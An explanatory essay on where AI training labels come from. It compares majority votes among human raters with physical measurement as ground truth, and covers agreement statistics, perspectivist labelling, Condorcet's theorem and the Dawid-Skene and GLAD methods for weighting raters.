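# Majority judgement and physical measurement as ground truth for AI training labels

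## What a training label is, and how a majority can be wrong about it

The Müller-Lyer figure is an optical illusion that the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer devised in 1889. Its best-known form has two straight lines of equal length. One ends in fins that fold back over the line, like arrowheads, and the other in fins that spread outwards, like the tails of arrows. Most people say the line with outward fins is longer, but a ruler gives the same reading for both.

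Suppose a company wants an AI system that compares lengths in pictures, and pays a hundred people to say which line in each picture is longer. For this figure, perhaps ninety would choose the line with outward fins. The company would record that answer as correct, and the system would learn it. The votes would not reveal the mistake, because nearly all of them agree. AI developers face the same problem whenever they use a majority vote to settle a question that an instrument, a test or a later outcome could have settled.

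The ninety are wrong about which line is longer, but their answer would be correct if the company had asked which line looks longer, as a designer of road signs might. The ruler would then be irrelevant. Psychologists measure how long a line looks separately from its true length. *Testing day* reports an experiment in which participants clicked buttons to adjust the length of a plain line until it seemed to match the one in the illusion. The size of the illusion is the difference between the length they chose and the true length, so it can't be measured without observers.

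Researchers have also used the figure in a task much like labelling. In *Global and local perceptual style, field-independence, and central coherence*, participants pressed one of three keys to say whether a plain line was longer than, shorter than or the same length as a line with fins. Some pairs were equal but looked unequal, and others were unequal but looked equal. The experimenters' answer key did not depend on how the lines looked to anyone. Visual expertise may not help much either. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* compared visual experts with other people on Müller-Lyer lines. When the lines differed in length by 28–36%, the experts were right 96% of the time and the others 87%. When they differed by 4–20%, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

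### Labels for learning and labels for grading

A label is the answer attached to an input, such as "dog" attached to a photograph. In supervised learning, developers collect many of these pairs and use them to train a model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. The training program computes how far the output is from the label, shifts the numbers slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this over thousands or millions of examples. The program checks outputs only against the labels, not against the things they describe. If two lines are equal but the label names the outward-finned one as longer, the program counts an output of "equal" as an error and moves the numbers away from it.

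Developers use only some of their labels for training. *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how computer scientists build the algorithm with one part of the human-labelled answers and then evaluate it. The labels used for evaluation, called test labels, come from examples held back from training.

Wrong labels affect training and testing differently. In training, scattered mistakes partly cancel, so a model trained on ten thousand images of dogs, three hundred of them labelled "cat" at random, can still learn what dogs look like. Mistakes that follow a pattern don't cancel, because the model learns the pattern. In testing, even scattered mistakes distort the score. If 10% of the test labels in a yes/no task are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the label errors, scores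 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that has learned to repeat the raters' mistakes exactly outscores both, at 100%.

Foody, in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, points out that analysts of satellite maps typically treat their reference data as perfect, which it rarely is, and that errors in it can make a map's apparent accuracy very different from its real accuracy. The problem is more serious when developers want a model to do better than people. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, call it a conundrum to train and grade such a model on answers from the people it should surpass.

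### Why developers ask several raters

A rater is whoever judges what an example's label should be, and a single rater is unreliable. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling teams. The interviewees attributed many errors to fatigue, or to shortcuts such as judging the mood of a text from its keywords. Tired raters tend to slip on different examples, so when several people judge the same example, the careful answers usually outnumber the slips (a later section gives the arithmetic). The majority label is the answer that most raters give.

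The method also scales. ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to train many image classifiers, drew on about 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries. Its makers kept an image once enough workers agreed on what it showed. Often nothing better is available, and Harvey and colleagues remark that raters would be unnecessary if the truth were available for every example.

A majority vote cannot remove a shared error, which is a mistake that most raters make on the same example. Raters may all misunderstand the concept in the same way, bring the same bad assumption to it, or misread a vague instruction in the same way. Human vision can also cause shared errors, as it does with the Müller-Lyer figure, and rewriting the instructions would not prevent those.

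### How "ground truth" came to mean agreement

Machine learning researchers usually call the labels they treat as correct "ground truth", a phrase that once had a literal meaning. It has been used since the 1960s in remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface through instruments on aircraft and satellites. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, defined it as measurements and observations of the type, size, condition and other physical or chemical properties of the materials that the instruments were sensing from above. People collected it on site, for example by going to a cornfield and looking. For water temperatures, even a two-hour gap between the surface reading and the flight could matter.

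Hoffer's ground truth already relied partly on what people reported. His team could see the direction of the crop rows, but had to ask the farmer for the seed variety and planting date. The farmer had planted the field, so he was better placed to answer than a stranger looking at a photograph of it. Hoffer preferred the term "surface observations" to "ground truth", which he reported had fallen into disfavour, partly because errors in collecting the data had sometimes made the "truth" false.

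A NASA manual used the phrase "ground truth" for work close to machine learning. Joyce (1978), in *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information*, set out how field staff in Mississippi should document sites with uniform land cover, such as a soybean field. The recommended site covered about 16 hectares, or around 30 cells of data from the Landsat satellite's scanner, and one field agent could manage about six sites a day. The computer then used these sites as references to recognise the same cover elsewhere, a step Joyce described with the word "train", in quotation marks. Apart from its scale, this is supervised learning as practised now, with labels that field staff recorded on site.

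Later users kept the phrase "ground truth" while the source of the labels changed. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, finds three uses of it in recent work. Some writers still mean the best available outside measure. Others mean whatever labels the labellers, human or automatic, have assigned. A third group rejects the idea of a single correct answer and treats disagreement among raters as information worth training on. The second use is the one in which agreement comes to be treated as truth. Harvey and colleagues describe how a team keeps the majority's answer for each example, calls it a "silver label", and uses it in place of the truth. *Discipline and Label* (2024) attributes the assumption of one neutral truth per example to technical simplicity, which seems fair, since most training programs are built to take one answer per example.

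The term "ground truth" lost part of its meaning when it moved from remote sensing to AI labelling. One remote sensing definition, quoted by Högberg and colleagues, requires direct measurement at ground level "rather than by interpretation of remotely obtained data". Raters who vote on the contents of a photograph are doing the interpretation that this definition rules out. They have only the image, so they lack the separate evidence that let an observer on the ground contradict it. Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, would drop the phrase altogether, even in remote sensing.

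The name can also obscure what a label records. Högberg and colleagues give the example of a widely used mushroom dataset whose labels, "edible" and "poisonous", derive from a field guide. The compiler grouped mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones, a sensible precaution for people who might eat them. But those mushrooms can no longer be identified in the data, so every model tested on it since has been scored as if they were known to be poisonous.

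### Reliability, validity and four statistics

Reliability is how far repeated judgements or measurements of the same thing agree with one another. If 95 of 100 observers pick the outward-finned line, and 93 of those pick it again a month later, their judgements are highly reliable. Validity is how far a judgement or measurement captures the target, the thing in the world that the label should record. The 95 answers are valid if the target is how long the lines look, but wrong if it is their actual length.

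Labelling teams mostly check whether raters agree with each other, and seldom ask the same rater to label something twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 reported such a repeat test. Several of their interviewees knew that high agreement does not prove labels correct, but pursued it because they felt that outsiders would not accept their labels without it.

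The usual figure for agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 scans healthy and agree on 90 scans overall. By chance they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is much less impressive than "90% agreement". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, but there is no settled threshold for a good value. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the raters are right. Suppose two raters judge which line is longer in a series of Müller-Lyer figures, where the two lines are equal and the one with outward fins is on the left in half the figures and on the right in the other half. If both raters always choose the line with outward fins,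 their kappa is 1 but every answer is wrong.

Sensitivity and specificity compare judgements with the target, so they need a reference measurement, such as an instrument reading, test result or recorded outcome. Suppose 200 people with sore wrists have an X-ray and then a CT scan. The CT scan gives a more detailed image, so it serves as the reference here. The CT scans show 50 fractures.

- Sensitivity is the share of true positives called positive. If the majority of raters reading the X-rays finds 40 of the 50 fractures, its sensitivity is 40/50, or 80%.
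- Specificity is the share of true negatives called negative. If the same majority clears 135 of the 150 unbroken wrists, its specificity is 135/150, or 90%.

Describing a judge requires both numbers. A panel that called every wrist unbroken would be right for 150 of the 200 patients, or 75%, but would have a sensitivity of zero.

Many models give a score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the threshold above which a case counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity, at every possible threshold. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC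 of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. If a model gives two broken wrists scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two sound ones 0.6 and 0.2, the broken wrist has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

That last figure depends on the labels as much as on the model. If a panel of raters mislabels the two middle cases, calling the wrist that scored 0.6 "broken" and the one that scored 0.4 "sound", the same model with the same four scores has an AUC of 1.

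### The question and its two main answers

When a reference measurement contradicts an example's majority label, people who work with labels give two main answers about which to train the model on and which to grade it against. The choice depends largely on what the label should record, and the next section offers a test for that.

One answer is that measurement should correct the majority wherever it is available. If the label stands for a length, a fracture or a crop, the raters' opinion is only a substitute for checking, and it should not count once someone has checked. The case is strongest for systems meant to notice what people miss, because a model graded on the raters' answers is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with them. But measurements also involve choices, which weakens the argument. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of new impact craters on Mars in which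 a crater counted as "fresh" only if one image showed the ground before the impact and another showed it after. Some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because there was no earlier image. Correcting a geologist's judgement to match that label might make the training data less accurate.

The other answer is that for many labels, the raters' judgement is what the model should learn. Whether a remark is insulting, or which of two replies a reader would prefer, is a fact about people, and no instrument could overrule their judgement. Harvey and colleagues even count an AI-generated answer as a faulty label in a task meant to elicit human preferences, whatever the answer says, because the rater isn't human. Those who hold this view often distrust the majority as well, since a vote discards the minority's reading of an ambiguous sentence along with the careless mistakes. A majority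 can also be wrong if the raters don't represent the people whose judgement the labels are meant to capture. When OpenAI used the preferences of 40 contractors to adjust its language model GPT-3, its researchers warned that the group was "clearly not representative" of everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

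## Deciding what the label is meant to record

The wording of a label often leaves open what it should record. Suppose a company labels videos of drivers as "drunk" or "sober". "Drunk" could mean that the driver had a certain amount of alcohol in the blood, was over the legal limit, or looked drunk to the people watching. A blood test measures the amount of alcohol. To tell whether that amount was illegal, the company also needs the limit, which is 0.08% in most American states and 0.05% in much of Europe. Only the viewers' votes show whether the driver looked drunk to them.

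### Quantities, conventions and responses

The amount of alcohol doesn't depend on what observers think, and neither does the thickness of a retina, which an eye scanner can measure in thousandths of a millimetre. Opinions about such a quantity may be very accurate, but someone has to measure it to find out. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, recalls the livestock competition that Francis Galton wrote about in 1907, where hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds. Galton knew how accurate this was because the ox was also weighed, at 1,198 pounds.

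People decided by convention where categories such as "over the limit" and the grades on a clinical scale begin and end, though the state of the blood or tissue doesn't depend on that decision. Raters can all misapply these boundaries, and they may find that others would be more useful, but they can't find that the boundaries are false. Högberg and colleagues describe a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When the researchers assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes, a new model reached 92%. The better choice of classes depends on which distinctions matter to the people picking a landing site for a rover, since neither set is the true one.

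Sometimes the thing being recorded is just the result of an agreed procedure. Kucharski's example is LIBOR, a former benchmark interest rate defined as an average of estimates that banks submitted. The average could be a wrong estimate of banks' borrowing costs, but it was still LIBOR by definition.

How the driver looks to viewers is a human response, like offence, preference or pain. People are the authority on their own responses, so the team has to say whose response the label records. Kucharski shows the trouble with leaving this open, using GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that raters tagged with 28 emotion categories. Five raters read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers, ranging from admiration to relief. The final dataset keeps an emotion only if at least two raters chose it, so it lists this comment only as "approval",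 which only two of the five had picked.

It isn't clear whose emotion that is. If the label was meant to record what the writer felt, the writer was the person to ask. If it was meant to record what readers sensed, it is wrong for most of them. A model trained on these labels predicted them better than 87% of the raters did. This suggests that the model learned which labels the two-vote rule produces, but not necessarily that it reads emotions better than most people.

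### Could everyone agree and still be wrong?

A simple test is whether every rater could look carefully, give the same answer and still be wrong. If so, whatever would show the error is a candidate for the reference measurement. If not, the raters' answers are what the label should record, and there is nothing for a measurement to correct.

| Label | Could every rater agree and be wrong? | What would show it |
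|---|---|---|
| Thickness of a retina | Yes | A scan that measures depth |
| Grade of a tumour | Yes about whether the tissue meets the criteria, no about what the criteria are | The written scale and a better sample of the tissue |
| "In pain", for a patient on video | Yes, unless the patient is one of the raters | The patient's own report |
| "Toxic" | Depends on the definition | The site's rules, or a survey of its readers |
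| "Helpful" | Yes about whether the advice works, no about whether the raters liked it | The result of following the advice |
| "Factually correct" | Yes, if the claim is clear enough to check | Records, experiments or measurements |

"Toxic" is the most ambiguous of these. If it means that a comment breaks a website's written rules, it is a convention, and the raters can all misread the rules. If it means "this offends me", each rater is the authority on their own answer, barring misclicks. Moderators often want to know whether the comment would offend the people who read the site. That is still a response, but it is other people's, so the raters can all be wrong about it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on labelling, cites evidence that raters are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. A panel with no members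 of the targeted group could therefore agree that a comment is harmless when it isn't.

The label "helpful" covers both how people respond to a reply and whether its advice works. Raters may all like a reply that explains how to repair a computer program, even if the program still crashes when the user follows the advice. A test run can show that the raters were wrong about the repair, but not that they were wrong to find the explanation pleasant to read.

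Even a label for factual correctness needs conventions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives sample claims that raters might have to mark as true, false or unverifiable. "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" is true however people vote. "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" is harder. The paper treats "false" as the right answer and "unverifiable" as a mistake, but a rater could reasonably object that the claim doesn't identify the study. Somebody has to decide how to handle claims like that before the facts can determine the label.

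### How a concept becomes a label

Harvey and colleagues treat labelling as measurement, with four stages taken from the social sciences. In systematization, the team collecting the labels writes an explicit definition of the concept, such as "a comment that would offend most regular readers of this site". In operationalization, it turns the definition into an instrument, which for labels is usually a question, a set of allowed answers and guidelines. In application, raters use the instrument on each example. In interrogation, the team checks how reliable and valid the results are.

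Many teams seem not to define what their labels are meant to record. Harvey and colleagues cite a review of datasets that mark negation in text, which found that a third had no guidelines. Without a definition, a team can hardly check whether its labels are valid, so it is left reporting how much its annotators agree.

A team can raise agreement between raters in a way that makes the labels less valid. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, such as sexualised remarks about a woman. People interrupt each other in court, and the interviewee's team couldn't settle whether a broken-up exchange contained one remark or three. They chose to treat longer stretches of text as one unit because they expected this to increase agreement. A remark that came up three times then counted once, although, as the interviewee pointed out, hearing something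 five times affects a listener more than hearing it once.

Other checks provide more evidence about validity, such as testing whether the data contain information they shouldn't. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of widely used language benchmarks in which researchers could predict who had written an example. The examples therefore reflected their writers' habits as well as the skill the benchmark should test.

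Harvey and colleagues also separate five sources of labelling problems. Suppose the raters disagree about whether the comment "Nice work, genius" is offensive.

- Error: some raters didn't follow the instructions. The team can retrain them, give them feedback or drop them.
- Ambiguity: the instructions don't mention sarcasm, so the team has to improve them.
- Impossibility: the raters saw the comment without the conversation around it. Better instructions can't supply what is missing, so the team has to add the context or leave the example out.
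- Subjectivity: the raters have everything they need, but their values differ. Harvey and colleagues again suggest better instructions, or different categories.
- Identity: an answer came from the wrong kind of rater, such as a chatbot in a survey of human readers, and the team has to remove it.

Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who took low agreement as a sign of careless work and refused to pay large numbers of raters. If the instructions or the data were at fault, the next group of raters would have done no better. Two inexpensive additions help distinguish the causes of disagreement. A "cannot be labelled" option helps separate examples that lack information from instructions that are vague. Asking the same raters again later helps separate personal values from slips, since a person with a settled view will probably repeat it.

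Detailed instructions can reduce subjectivity, but they can also change what the label records. If the label should record what offends people, instructions on what counts as offensive will raise agreement by replacing the raters' reactions with the team's rules, perhaps without the team noticing.

### One shared truth, or one truth per rater

Chew and colleagues offer a statistical way to study disagreement. Their shared-truth model assumes that each example has one correct label, and it divides the error in an answer into three parts:

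recorded answer = true label + difficulty of the example + habits of the rater + passing lapse

When the labels are categories, the sum determines the probability of a correct answer, not the answer itself. A rater who lacks medical knowledge and denies on two occasions that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures is showing a habit. A rater who says in one session that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then denies it in the next, has had a lapse.

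Their other model gives each rater a separate truth about each example:

rater's own truth = shared reading of the example + rater's stable departure from it

If one rater always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, both are right by their own standards. They can still make mistakes. A rater who considers sarcasm offensive may miss it or be too tired to read properly.

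To choose between the models, Chew and colleagues look at how raters judge one another's answers. They use the VariErr data, which Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues collected in two rounds (*VARIERR NLI*, 2024). In the first round, four raters read 500 pairs of sentences. They marked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer in a sentence. In the second round, at least a month later, the same four raters read all 1,933 explained answers, including their own, with no names attached, and judged whether each explanation made sense.

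In one pair, the first sentence put the price of newspaper preprints at perhaps as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second put it at up to $5. Two raters chose "neither", because the first sentence sets no upper limit. One chose "follows" and another "contradicts", and both later rejected their own explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only when everyone who gave it later rejects their own explanation for it. By that definition, 188 of the 500 pairs had at least one error. Removing the answers that raters had themselves rejected raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle several raters. Much of the disagreement remained, but the team had drawn its sentences from a collection in which earlier raters already disagreed.

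Chew and colleagues then examined what predicted whether a judge would accept an answer. They split the variation into differences between examples, judges, the people who wrote the answers, and particular pairs of writer and judge. If differences between examples dominate, some examples are simply hard, and a shared truth is plausible. If differences between writers and pairs dominate, people seem to be following different standards, and one truth per rater is more plausible.

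The variance on the VariErr data was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for examples, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for authors. These figures fit neither pattern well. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to one truth per rater, because judges differed consistently and some pairs regularly accepted each other's reasoning. But the variance for judges, the largest of the four, may only mean that some people are stricter than others, which can happen even when they share a truth. The four raters also formed only 16 pairs, counting each rater with themselves.

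Better support for their conclusion comes from the sentences for which raters accepted more than one label. Compared with other sentences, the odds that an answer departed from the consensus were about nine times as high, but the odds that a rater later rejected their own answer were about a third lower. Chew and colleagues identified these sentences from the same set of judgements, which probably explains some of the contrast.

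They describe the diagnostic as "evidence toward, not a proof of" genuine differences in interpretation. Two raters may agree regularly because they use the same faulty shortcut, or because both are experts and the others are novices. The diagnostic also can't detect an error that all the raters share, such as the one caused by the Müller-Lyer figure, because it compares raters only with each other. Even the "true label" in Chew and colleagues' shared-truth analysis is the label that received the most approval from raters. If experts and novices guessed a retina's thickness from photographs, their answers could look like two truths although the retina has one thickness. A team should therefore decide what kind of target it has before running the diagnostic, and use the results to understand the disagreement.

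### The perspectivist case against a single label

If each rater has a separate truth, it makes little sense to train a model on one answer per example. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, want developers to be wary of single labels much more generally. They call this position perspectivism. In its weak form, a team gathers many opinions and considers them all, but still settles on one label. In its strong form, the team keeps all the answers through training or testing. The easiest way to do this in training is to copy the example once for each rater. If seven of ten raters call a comment toxic, the training data contain seven copies labelled "toxic" and three labelled "not toxic".

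There are good reasons to keep all the answers instead of only the majority's. A majority label can misrepresent nearly everyone who took part. In a study that Cabitza and colleagues cite, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none of them agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time. Voting also discards the information that a case was borderline, which is when a doctor using the model most needs a warning. It presents the larger group's opinion as neutral advice, so people with a minority view may never learn that anyone shared it. Some researchers have also found that models predict better when trained on all the answers, for example in detecting hate speech.

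Munir and colleagues add that working conditions can make raters agree even when their opinions differ, so that a majority vote doesn't accurately count those opinions. Raters in insecure jobs, who may lose pay over an unusual answer, learn to give the answer they think the client wants. Raters who only check labels suggested by a model tend to confirm any plausible suggestion.

Perspectivists extend the argument beyond matters of taste. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) point out that doctors also disagree heavily, with a kappa of only 0.25 when grading ovarian cancer slides. They call full objectivity "a mirage", because even a sensor's reading depends on the circumstances in which someone took it.

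The perspectivist argument goes too far when it is applied to a physical quantity. If ten people guess a driver's blood alcohol from a video, the spread of their guesses shows how hard the task is, but the driver still had only one level. Perspectivists themselves assume that there are facts to get right. Cabitza and colleagues warn that some objects are so complex "that most of the raters can actually get them wrong", which is possible only if there is a right answer. Keeping all ten guesses may be a useful record of uncertainty, but it doesn't make any of them as authoritative as a blood test.

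A better objection is Högberg and colleagues' earlier point that measurement also involves choices, such as when to measure. A blood test two hours after the drive will give a different figure from one at the roadside. But those choices determine which quantity the team measures and how accurately. Once the team has decided to record blood alcohol at the time of driving, a poor test is a reason to look for a better one. Careful raters might estimate that level more accurately than a bad enough instrument, so the team has to test the instrument before trusting it, but both are still judged by how close they come to the actual level.

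Perspectivism remains convincing for responses, where people can differ without anyone being mistaken. Conventions fall in between, because people can dispute the criteria for a grade, but whether a slide meets those criteria usually has a correct answer. Cabitza and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has a general method for separating subjectivity from error, so a team that keeps every answer will keep some mistakes along with the minority views.

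### Labels that mix fact and taste

Many useful labels combine a fact with a person's response. Munir and colleagues cite research on street safety in which men didn't notice risks that women experienced. A rater who answers "Is this street safe?" from a photograph may be guessing at the crime rate, reporting a feeling, or both, and the team can't separate the two afterwards. It would do better to ask "Would you feel safe walking here alone at night?" and to keep women's and men's answers separate. The number of assaults on that street should come from police records or a survey of victims, since a photograph doesn't show it.

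Suppose 100 people compare two language model replies to a medical question, and 70 prefer the friendlier one, which gives the wrong dose of a drug. If the only question was "Which reply is better?", the majority label favours the reply with the wrong dose. If the team collecting the labels asked about friendliness, clarity and accuracy separately, it can check the dose against a reference book and use the votes for friendliness and clarity. It must then decide how much each part counts, perhaps by rejecting any reply with a wrong dose before it compares tone.

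Even when raters are asked about each quality separately, their answer to one question can affect their answer to another. Cabitza and colleagues list the halo effect among the biases of raters, where a good impression of one quality influences the judgement of other qualities. Raters who enjoyed the friendly reply may also rate it as more accurate, so it's safer to give the factual question to different people, or to check the facts without raters.

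On matters of taste, the team still has to choose whose taste to record. Kucharski suggests three options. The team can train the model to copy one expert, as an investment firm might do with its economist's reading of the news. It can define the target as the consensus, as the users of LIBOR did. Or it can train the model to predict how people's answers divide, so that a comment that offends three readers in ten gets a label of 30%.

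## Combining several judgements, and the errors that voting keeps

A label has a right answer if it records a quantity or whether an example meets a written rule. Voting is one way to estimate that answer. Its accuracy depends on how often each rater is right and whether the raters tend to be wrong about the same examples.

### When more raters help

Suppose an odd number of raters, n, answer a yes/no question. Each is right with probability p, and a mistake by one rater makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. The majority is right whenever more than half of the raters are, so its accuracy is the total probability of those outcomes:

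accuracy of the majority = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of raters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n. If five raters are each right 70% of the time, all five are right 16.8% of the time, exactly four are right 36.0% of the time, and exactly three are right 30.9% of the time, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

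The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below one half.

| Number of raters | Each right 90% of the time | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 78.4% | 35.2% |
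| 5 | 99.1% | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 92.2% | 24.7% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 2% |

Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, used this formula to ask when extra votes are worth paying for. Extra votes help most when raters are moderately unreliable, and add little when raters are already right 90% of the time. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best rater. If three raters are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so using only the third rater's answers would be more accurate.

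When there are two possible labels, raters who are right 40% of the time do worse than chance. Many people are that inaccurate on particular examples, though few are on a whole task. A rater who is right 70% of the time overall might be right 90% of the time on easy examples, which make up 60% of the data, and 40% of the time on the rest. If accuracy were 70% on every example, the majority of five such raters would be right 83.7% of the time. Instead, their majority is right on 99.1% of the easy examples and 31.7% of the hard ones, or 72.2% overall. With 101 raters, the majority is right about 61% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. Ipeirotis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a rater's accuracy is the same for every example.

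### Why more votes remove only part of the error

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that separates the two effects. They derived it for language models that train on votes among their own answers (covered in a later section), but it applies equally well to votes among people.

Imagine that a team could ask everyone it might have hired about one example with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if most of them would be wrong and 0 if most would be right. The team actually asks only a few of them. Let V be the probability that the majority of those few differs from the majority of the whole population. The probability U that the majority label is wrong is then

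U = B + (1 − 2B)V

If B is 0, U equals V, so the label is wrong only when the team draws an unrepresentative sample. If B is 1, U equals 1 − V, so the label is right only when the sample is unrepresentative.

Collecting more votes reduces V, because a larger sample is more likely to have the same majority as the population. Wang and colleagues show that V is at most exp(−2m(p − 0.5)²), where m is the number of votes and p is the share of the population that is right. B doesn't depend on m. On the hard examples above, p is 40% and B is 1, so going from 5 votes to 101 reduces V from 31.7% to about 2% but raises the chance of a wrong label from 68.3% to about 98%. As m grows, the error rate of the majority labels over a whole dataset approaches the share of examples for which B is 1.

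The Müller-Lyer figure is an extreme case. If nine people in ten would choose the line with outward fins, a majority vote of five people gives the wrong label 99.1% of the time.

The votes on one example can't show whether B is 0 or 1. Suppose 60 of 100 raters say that a wrist is broken. Raters like these are right about 60% of the time on this wrist if it is broken, and about 40% of the time if it isn't. The 60 votes fit both cases equally well, and asking another 10,000 people would only measure the 60% more precisely. Wang and colleagues call B "generally unidentifiable" without outside supervision and don't try to correct it. Their training method only limits the damage from V.

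### Weighting raters without an answer key

The votes on other examples also show which raters often disagree with everyone else. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) uses these disagreements to estimate how often each observer makes a mistake, without knowing the true answers. The paper was about errors in patient records, but labelling teams now use the method widely. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) gives a simple version for yes/no labels.

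Suppose raters A to E look at X-rays of eight wrists and mark each one broken (+) or sound (−). A and B are right every time, so wrists 1 to 4 are broken and the others are sound. The algorithm receives only the votes. The last three columns give its estimated probability that each wrist is broken.

| Wrist | A | B | C | D | E | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
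| 1 | + | + | + | + | − | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | + | + | + | − | + | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 3 | + | + | − | + | + | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | − | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 5 | − | − | − | − | + | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 6 | − | − | − | + | − | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 7 | − | − | + | − | − | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 8 | − | − | − | − | − | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A majority vote gets wrist 4 wrong, because C, D and E all happened to miss the fracture. The algorithm corrects it as follows.

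1. It starts with the share of raters who said "broken". The eight probabilities add up to 3.4, so it expects 3.4 broken wrists and 4.6 sound ones.
2. It estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity as if those probabilities were correct. A called wrists 1 to 4 broken, and their probabilities add up to 2.8, so A's sensitivity is 2.8/3.4, or 82.4%. The same calculation gives C 52.9%. Both have a specificity of 73.9%. B's figures are the same as A's, and D's and E's are the same as C's. The estimated share of broken wrists is 3.4/8, or 42.5%.
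3. It recalculates the probability for each wrist. If wrist 4 is broken, the chance of two votes for "broken" from A and B and three for "sound" from the others is 0.824² × 0.471³, or 0.071. If the wrist is sound, the chance is 0.261² × 0.739³, or 0.027. Multiplying these by the shares of broken and sound wrists gives 0.0300 and 0.0158, so the new probability that the wrist is broken is 0.0300/(0.0300 + 0.0158), or about 0.66.
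4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The estimate for wrist 4 passes one half after one round and is above 0.99 after three. The algorithm ends with the true scores for all five raters: 100% sensitivity and specificity for A and B, and 50% sensitivity and 75% specificity for C, D and E. It can do so because C, D and E each disagreed with all the other raters on two wrists besides wrist 4, while A and B never did.

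Weighting each rater's vote can give a similar result. In Raykar and colleagues' version, a rater's weight is the log-odds of their sensitivity plus the log-odds of their specificity, where the log-odds of a probability x is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). A rater with 90% for both gets a weight of 4.4 and one with 60% for both gets 0.8, so one rater of the first kind can outvote five of the second.

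Raykar and colleagues tested a fuller version, which also uses measurements taken from the images, on cases where a biopsy had shown whether a growth was cancer. In one test they simulated one expert and seven novices reading mammograms. The algorithm's labels had an AUC of 0.967 against the biopsies, and majority labels had 0.872. But they had programmed the simulated readers to make independent errors, as the algorithm assumes. When four real radiologists read breast MRI scans of 75 growths, the gap was much smaller, at 0.944 against 0.937. The algorithm's labels were still more useful for training. A classifier trained on them scored 0.879, compared with 0.828 for one trained on majority labels and 0.909 for one trained on the biopsy results.

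### Allowing for difficult examples

The Dawid-Skene method gives a rater the same sensitivity and specificity for every example. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a difficulty for each example. Their model, GLAD, sets the probability that a rater labels an image correctly at

1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

where easiness is always positive. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time on an image with an easiness of 2, but only 60% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2. A rater with an ability of zero is guessing. Someone who has the two labels the wrong way round has a negative ability, and the model in effect reverses their votes. It estimates the abilities, the difficulties and the labels together, by alternating between them in the same way as before.

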